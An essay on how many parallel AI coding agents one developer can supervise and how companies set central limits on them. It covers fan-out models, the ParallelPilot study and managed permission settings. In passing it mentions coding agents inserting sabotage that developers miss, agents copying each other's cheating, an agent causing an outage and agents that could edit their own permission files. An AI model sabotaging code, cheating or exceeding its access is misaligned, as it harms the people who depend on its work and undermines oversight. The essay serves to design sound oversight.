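Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users never had more than two agent sessions active at once over 30 days. The researchers had expected more people to run three or four. The data covers only Claude Code, so it would miss a Codex agent running at the same time. It also shows how many agents people run, which may be fewer than they could supervise.

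Developers who regularly use parallel agents run slightly more. For *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft interviewed 14 colleagues with extensive experience of running more than two sessions at once. The most common setup, used by eight of them, was three sessions. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, except for one who had sent small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents in parallel and 49% with one.

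Groth quotes a developer who runs up to ten agents on most days and whose brain is "fried" by the end of the day. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. The first, *N*, is how long a robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The second, *I*, is how much attention it then needs from the person:

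fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of the developer's time to check the result and write the next request. The developer can supervise four agents, a fan-out of 12 / 4 + 1. While the developer deals with one agent, the other three work, and each one stops just as the developer becomes free. If the developer reviews the code more carefully and takes 12 minutes instead of four, the fan-out falls to two.

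A developer who reads every line may be able to supervise even fewer agents. Long and colleagues cite figures suggesting that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Each minute of writing therefore creates 3.5 to 10 minutes of reading, which gives a fan-out of 1.1 to 1.3 agents. Real agents spend much of their time reading files and running tests, so the true ratio is less extreme.

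A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more finished work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can leave a robot alone for longer if it moves more slowly. Similarly, a model that took 24 minutes over each task instead of 12 would raise the fan-out from four to seven, but the developer would still finish at most 15 four-minute checks an hour.

### Queues and switching

The formula assumes that agents stop at convenient moments. In practice, two may finish together while the developer has had nothing to do for five minutes. Suppose the 12 and four minutes are only averages, and both times vary at random (with an exponential distribution). The standard queueing model for one mechanic who looks after several machines then gives these results:

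| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait for attention | Checks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | None | 3.8 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.0 minute | 7.1 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.4 minutes | 9.8 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.2 minutes | 11.9 |
| 5 | 89% | 6.5 minutes | 13.3 |
| 6 | 95% | 9.3 minutes | 14.2 |

The second agent adds more than three checks an hour, but the sixth adds less than one and leaves the developer almost no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the developer in this example should stop at three agents.

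The table still assumes that a check takes four minutes however many agents are running. Olsen and Goodrich expect it to take longer as robots are added, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what it was doing. They think this second step is probably the biggest limit on fan-out. If running four agents added two minutes to every check, the developer would finish about nine an hour, which is fewer than with three agents and no extra delay.

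### Problems that the operator hasn't noticed

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the original formula. If *W* is the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention, then:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

With 12 minutes alone, four of attention and four of waiting, the estimate falls from four agents to 2.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator in a test with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, for example when it was circling a target and needed an order to fire. Including these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

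More automation didn't remove the problem. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and the estimate still fell by 36%. Another version suggested ways to spread out busy periods, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are weak evidence, but unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay at both low and high workloads.

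The revised formula is probably too strict for coding agents. A drone that waits may fly into danger, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question is only idle. A developer who doesn't mind idle agents can run more than the formula allows, though with little extra output. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* similarly finds that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the original fan-out estimate, and that it depends partly on the order in which the person deals with the robots. The drone result applies better to an agent that has misunderstood the task and is still working, because it keeps adding code that will be thrown away until the developer notices.

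Experiments also show how much the number depends on the robots and the work. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race to search simulated mazes with 18 robots available, and measured the average number active. The average was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a short route. With the route-planning robots, it rose to 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles, and fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a lower-resolution screen forced people to scroll. A fixed limit of three agents would have been too high for the simplest robots and far too low for the best ones.

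The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on trust. Olsen and Wood first measured how long the robots could run without help, but this overestimated how long people left them alone. People often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they doubted it could manage a longer one. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the time a robot can work alone from the time the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots a person could supervise. The team fell further below its potential the more the person misjudged the robot's ability.

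For example, if an agent can safely work for 30 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 8.5. If the developer checks it every 10 minutes instead, the fan-out falls to 3.5. Checking that often may be right, since it is hard to know in advance which run will go wrong.

### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to make parallel agents easier to supervise. It is based on five practices they found in their interviews, whose initials spell PILOT:

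- Plan: divide the work into small tasks, decide their order, and give each agent the background and criteria it needs.
- Isolate: keep agents from interfering with each other. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the code or tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work.
- Log: write down what each agent has done and decided. Seven developers kept text files for this, partly because they forgot what they had asked for.
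- Observe: keep every agent's status in view. Ten arranged their screens so that they could see all active sessions at a glance.
- Triage: decide which agent needs help first. Developers looked for finished work, questions, errors and unusual delays, but they often missed questions and errors.

The tool has a planner that warns when two tasks would change the same file, a logger that summarizes each session, and a dashboard where an agent's card blinks when the agent needs an answer. The agents still run in their usual terminals.

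Sixteen developers then tried it. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small jobs, or tickets, on one prepared project with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six tickets on a second project without it. Half used the tool first. The ratings in this table run from 1 to 7:

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
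| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The headline result is a 63% increase in tickets completed per minute. The total number completed rose by 36%. It couldn't have risen much more, because 14 of the 16 people finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. Among those who finished all six both times, the tool cut the average time from about 16 minutes to 12 and a half.

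The last two rows show no significant improvement. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest one, but the other ratings improved much more. Participants became much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but didn't feel more able to correct it. Nine saw no difference between the setups in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the usual tools.

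In terms of fan-out, ParallelPilot seems to reduce waiting and some of the effort of switching. That should help most where unnoticed problems are the main cause of delay, as they were with the drones. It does much less to shorten the time a developer needs to judge the work.

The study can't show how many agents someone could supervise while also reviewing the agents' code, because participants didn't have to review code, merge it or handle pull requests. In the earlier example, a thorough review cut the fan-out from four to two. The tasks were also too short for people to forget much between visits. Most participants were fairly new to parallel agents and may have gained more from the planning help than an expert would. Participants also watched a video about the five practices before using the tool, so some of the benefit could have come from the video's advice. Six of the eight people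 who started with ParallelPilot said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would have made the measured difference smaller.

Two participants missed checking each session by hand, which they said had helped them remember what the agents were doing. Another said the tool encouraged "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of asking questions and inspecting the work.

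### Graicunas and the span of control

In management theory, a manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, thought most people could handle three to six subordinates, with the larger groups at the bottom of an organization, where each person has less responsibility.

In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why the limit is so low. His paper, reprinted in Gulick, Urwick and colleagues' *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937), argues that managers count their subordinates but forget the relationships between them. For *n* subordinates, he counts three kinds:

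- The manager's relationship with each person: *n*
- Each person's relationship with every other person, counted in both directions: *n*(*n* − 1)
- The manager's relationship with each person in every possible group of two or more: *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1)

Together these come to *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

| Subordinates | Manager with one person | Between subordinates | Manager with groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
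| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |

Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and probably four. But his formula counts possible relationships, including many groups that might never meet, and he had no measurements of how much work each relationship creates. Counting each pair and each group only once gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six.

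He also made an exception for subordinates whose work doesn't overlap. The general in charge of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) likewise says that the principle doesn't apply at the lowest level of supervision, where groups of workers repeat the same operation and managers can control the work through output figures.

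Coding agents on unrelated tasks fit this exception well. Five agents in five separate projects give the developer five relationships to manage, and if reliable tests can check the results, they replace the output figures. Most of the growth in Graicunas's count of relationships comes from groups, because people behave differently in front of their colleagues. Agents in separate sessions can't see each other, so that growth mostly disappears. It can return when agents share a record of their work, as in Vaid's experiments, where agents copied each other's cheating.

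When agents change the same program, any two of them may still make changes that clash. Five agents make ten pairs and six make 15. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than Graicunas's total, but checking for clashes takes attention. Suppose the developer spends one extra minute per check for every other agent running, to make sure the changes fit together. With three agents, each check takes six minutes instead of four, and the fan-out is exactly three. With a fourth, each check takes seven minutes and the fan-out drops to 2.7, so the developer can no longer keep up.

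Large organizations limit how many people each manager supervises by adding layers of management. Groth has similarly put another agent above his coordinating agents to follow up on stalled work and send him one summary each morning. But he still gets the questions about taste, direction and money, and he still calls himself the bottleneck.

### Is the developer a manager?

Six participants in the two studies by Long and colleagues compared supervising agents to managing people. One, a senior engineering manager, used to judge junior staff by their short daily updates and now checks agents in a similar way, looking at whether the approach makes sense as well as whether the work is progressing. Others gave agents different background files and assigned each one tasks that suited its files, much as they would choose between research assistants.

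The comparison with managing people is useful for dividing work, setting checkpoints and deciding which agents need help, but less useful for deciding how many agents to have. A developer can start three copies of an agent on the same bug, keep the best fix and delete the rest. Stopping an agent halfway hurts nobody, and an agent doesn't need a career, a fair share of interesting work or a reason to stay. A developer can therefore run eight agents in the morning and one in the afternoon, which no manager could do with staff.

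Checking is harder, however. An engineer who will have to answer for a faulty change has a good reason to test it first and admit any doubts, but the developer can't rely on that incentive with an agent, which bears no responsibility. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them. Sabotage is an extreme case, but the results show that a quick look provides little protection.

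Managers also learn whom to trust. If an experienced colleague works for seven and a half hours and then needs half an hour of discussion, the formula gives a fan-out of 16. The manager can accept such a short discussion because the colleague has a record of sound work and will mention anything unusual. A developer can build up similar experience with an agent, but an update may replace the underlying model overnight, and an agent's success at one kind of task is limited evidence that it will succeed at another. Until the developer has good reason to trust the agent with a particular kind of work, its output may need closer checking than a colleague's, which reduces the number of agents the developer can supervise.

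One participant in the ParallelPilot test compared the experience to an engineer becoming a manager, in that they focused more on goals but had less of the detailed knowledge needed to step in when an agent got into trouble. Engineering managers who lose touch with the code can still ask the engineers who report to them, but a developer whose agents write everything may have nobody else who knows it.

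## Who should set the limits, the developer or the organization?

The servers and databases that a developer's agents can reach usually belong to the whole company, so the company has good reason to set some limits itself, even though the developer may be able to keep up with four agents. But if the company dictates every setting, many will be wrong for the task at hand, and developers will look for ways around them.

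### The case for central rules

If each developer sets their own limits, one developer's agent can delete the production database even if the company's other 199 developers guard it carefully. A company-wide limit protects the database regardless of how carefully each developer reads approval prompts. Such a limit matters because developers differ widely in how much independence they give agents, and only about a fifth keep or check a record of what their agents did.

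Central rules are also harder for an agent to change. A developer's own settings sit in files that an agent running on the same account may be able to edit. In *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says* (Anthony, 2026), Coder's Josh Epstein says companies should put their controls in a layer agents can't touch. The argument is sound, though Coder has an interest in it because it sells development environments to companies.

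Companies also need to know what agents are doing. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without collecting any usage records.

### The case for local choice

The developer knows what a session is for. Kai Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. An administrator would struggle to write rules in advance for all these preferences, and each developer is still responsible for the result.

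Strict rules can also lead people to build their own alternatives. Nuro considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permission checks, but the engineers hated approving prompts. Before auto mode existed, Zhou started building a substitute. It sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed sensitive ones to a person on Slack. His design was sensible, but another engineer's might not be, and the company may not know about it.

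Central rules can remove a careful developer's protections. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a switch that makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. This disables reckless allow-rules, but also any ask-rule a developer added so they could approve every push.

### What administrators can enforce

Managed settings are settings that an organization's administrators fix and individual developers can't override. This table follows Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* as it stood in June 2026, and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*:

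| Control | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Sets the starting mode | Sets the starting approval and sandbox settings | Sets the starting permission level |
| Disabled modes | Auto mode, bypass mode or both | Any approval or sandbox setting missing from a permitted list | Assisted permissions, Allow all or both |
| Actions always denied | Deny-rules, plus hard blocks in the automated reviewer | Forbidden commands and unreadable files | Deny-rules for commands, files and web addresses |
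| Trusted destinations | A description for the reviewer and a list of network addresses | A description for the reviewer and a list of network addresses | A list of network addresses |
| Logs | Export to the company's own log system | Export to the company's own log system | Export, with separate switches for names, prompts and output |

In all three products, developers can switch from the default to another mode that administrators haven't disabled. Codex administrators can also require automatic review, which prevents developers from approving requests themselves.

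GitHub announced the first of its controls in June 2026 (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026) and extended managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July (GitHub, 2026). A Copilot ask-rule is now stricter than an ordinary prompt because neither "Allow all" nor an earlier approval satisfies it.

A short policy for Claude Code could look like this:

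```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "auto",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": ["Read(./secrets/**)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

New terminal sessions start in auto mode, but a developer can still choose Manual. Nobody can use bypass mode, Claude Code will not read the `secrets` folder, and every `git push` brings up a prompt.

### Where enforcement can fail

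Suppose the company saves this policy as a file on every laptop. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers don't read that file, so an administrator later sets a default model for them in Anthropic's online console. The laptops also fetch the console's settings. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source of managed settings, which is the console, so it ignores most of the file without a warning. Administrators can run `/status` to see which source is in force, or set recent versions to merge the sources.

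Codex fetches an organization's online rules when a developer signs in, but if the fetch fails and the laptop has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them. Administrators can prevent this by storing the same rules on the machine. Copilot administrators can instead require a fresh copy at startup, which in VS Code blocks Copilot until the download succeeds. The rules then always apply, but developers can't start Copilot offline.

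Each policy also covers only its own product. Anthropic notes that its managed settings don't apply to other tools, so a company whose developers also use Cursor has to set limits there separately. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that VS Code disables its Claude and Codex integrations by default wherever Copilot's managed settings apply, because those agents can't enforce them. An administrator can re-enable the integrations, but they then run without Copilot's rules.

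A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the policy file. Companies can use device-management software to restore the original on a schedule.

Logs can also be incomplete. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* warns that Anthropic's Compliance API, which companies use for audits, doesn't record every command Claude Code runs. For a full history, a company has to combine the API's data with Claude Code's exported logs and with device and network records. Fuller logs also carry more risk, because the captured content can include source code and the locations of secret files, as GitHub warns. For low-risk work, recording who ran a session, without its prompts and output, is a reasonable start.

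### Three companies that chose auto mode

Anthropic published the following accounts to promote auto mode, and it picked the customers.

Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through managed settings. Before that, staff maintained lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code rejected commands that were chained together. The company had given Claude Code to every department, including people who don't write software professionally and may not judge shell commands well. A central default makes the most sense for them. But teams working on Garner's core intellectual property adjusted auto mode's reviewer to be stricter or more lenient.

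Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing engineers toward bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers used bypass mode before and after the change. Those numbers would be a better test of the change than the 10% of sessions with a block.

A team at Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages. The agents run in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Less supervision during the run seems suitable here, provided that no price is published until somebody has approved the pull request.

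None of these accounts covers whether incidents became more or less common, so they show that companies can work this way, but not that doing so is safer.

### Amazon after its outages

Amazon tightened a rule after an incident, although it denies the best-known account of what happened. In December 2025, a fault disrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they are spending. The fault affected one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the disruption to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee also said there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

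Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denied there was a second AWS outage. But it introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The two explanations are compatible. An unsupervised agent may have made the change, and an engineer's overly broad role may have allowed it.

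In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that a meeting document had listed such changes as a factor in the incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

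Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is skeptical of these rebuttals and calls them "coping".

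The rule requiring peer review for production access is therefore confirmed, while the rule requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes is disputed. The peer review rule also seems better, because it depends on what a change can affect rather than on whether AI helped write it. At a company where AI helps with most changes, the sign-off rule would require senior engineers to approve most changes. Checking four changes a day from each of five colleagues, at 15 minutes each, would take a senior engineer five hours, and they would probably start approving changes without reading them properly.

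### A policy based on consequences

A company could apply the same principle to all its agents' work. For a web shop, the rules might be:

| | Prototype | Shared service | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A mock-up of a loyalty-points page | The checkout code that several teams use | Customers' accounts and orders |
| Likely cost of a bad mistake | One developer's afternoon | An hour without sales | Lost or leaked customer records |
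| Permission mode | The developer's choice, with bypass mode only in a container | Automated reviewer by default, bypass mode disabled | No mode gives the agent write access |
| Approval by a colleague | None | Before each merge | Of the exact script, which a deployment system then runs |
| Data the agent can use | Invented | A test database | A copy without personal details |
| Logs | Optional | Every command and who started the session | Every command and query, stored where the agent can't alter them |

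These are minimum limits, so a developer can choose stricter ones. Someone new to the checkout code might approve each edit, while a colleague who wrote it uses auto mode.

### When one task crosses all three

The main objection is that agents don't stay within one type of work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add loyalty points to the shop and starts it in a container, in bypass mode, because the first step is only a mock-up. An hour later the agent is editing the checkout code, and then it needs a new column in the live database. The permission mode applies to the whole session, so bypass mode stays on even though it is banned for the shared service. Asking the developer to switch modes at each boundary wouldn't help much, since they would have to be watching when the agent crossed it.

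The policy still works if the company enforces its most important limits at the destination:

1. The agent builds the mock-up freely, with invented data.
2. It edits its own copy of the checkout code and pushes a branch. The server that holds the repository refuses to merge the branch until a colleague approves it.
3. The container has no password for the live database, so the agent can only write the script that would add the column. A colleague reads the script, and the deployment system runs it.

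The permission mode makes no difference to the second and third steps. If the agent works overnight, it stops before changing the live database, and in the morning the developer finds a mock-up, a tested change to the checkout and a script to approve. The wait for approval is a small drawback compared with the damage a bad script could do to the database.

Rules about commands are a weaker defense. An ask-rule for the database's command-line program won't match a Python script that opens the same connection. Auto mode's reviewer blocks production migrations by default. It also blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved or starting another agent with its checks turned off. Bypass mode has no reviewer, so it lacks these protections.

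Enforcing limits at the destination doesn't help when the prototype itself becomes important. Colleagues may start using it, and then somebody may connect it to real customer accounts. The company needs a clear trigger for stricter rules, such as the first request for real data or the first user outside the team. At that point, a colleague should review everything the agent has written, because nobody had to review it before.

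The policy also fails if the agent has more access than the company thinks, as with Amazon's misconfigured role or the PocketOS token. Microsoft advises administrators to test the policy by trying a harmless action that it should block, and to check whether the action ran rather than rely on the agent's answer. In the shop, an administrator could ask an agent in a prototype container to read one row of a dummy table in the live database. If the row comes back, the container has access it shouldn't have.
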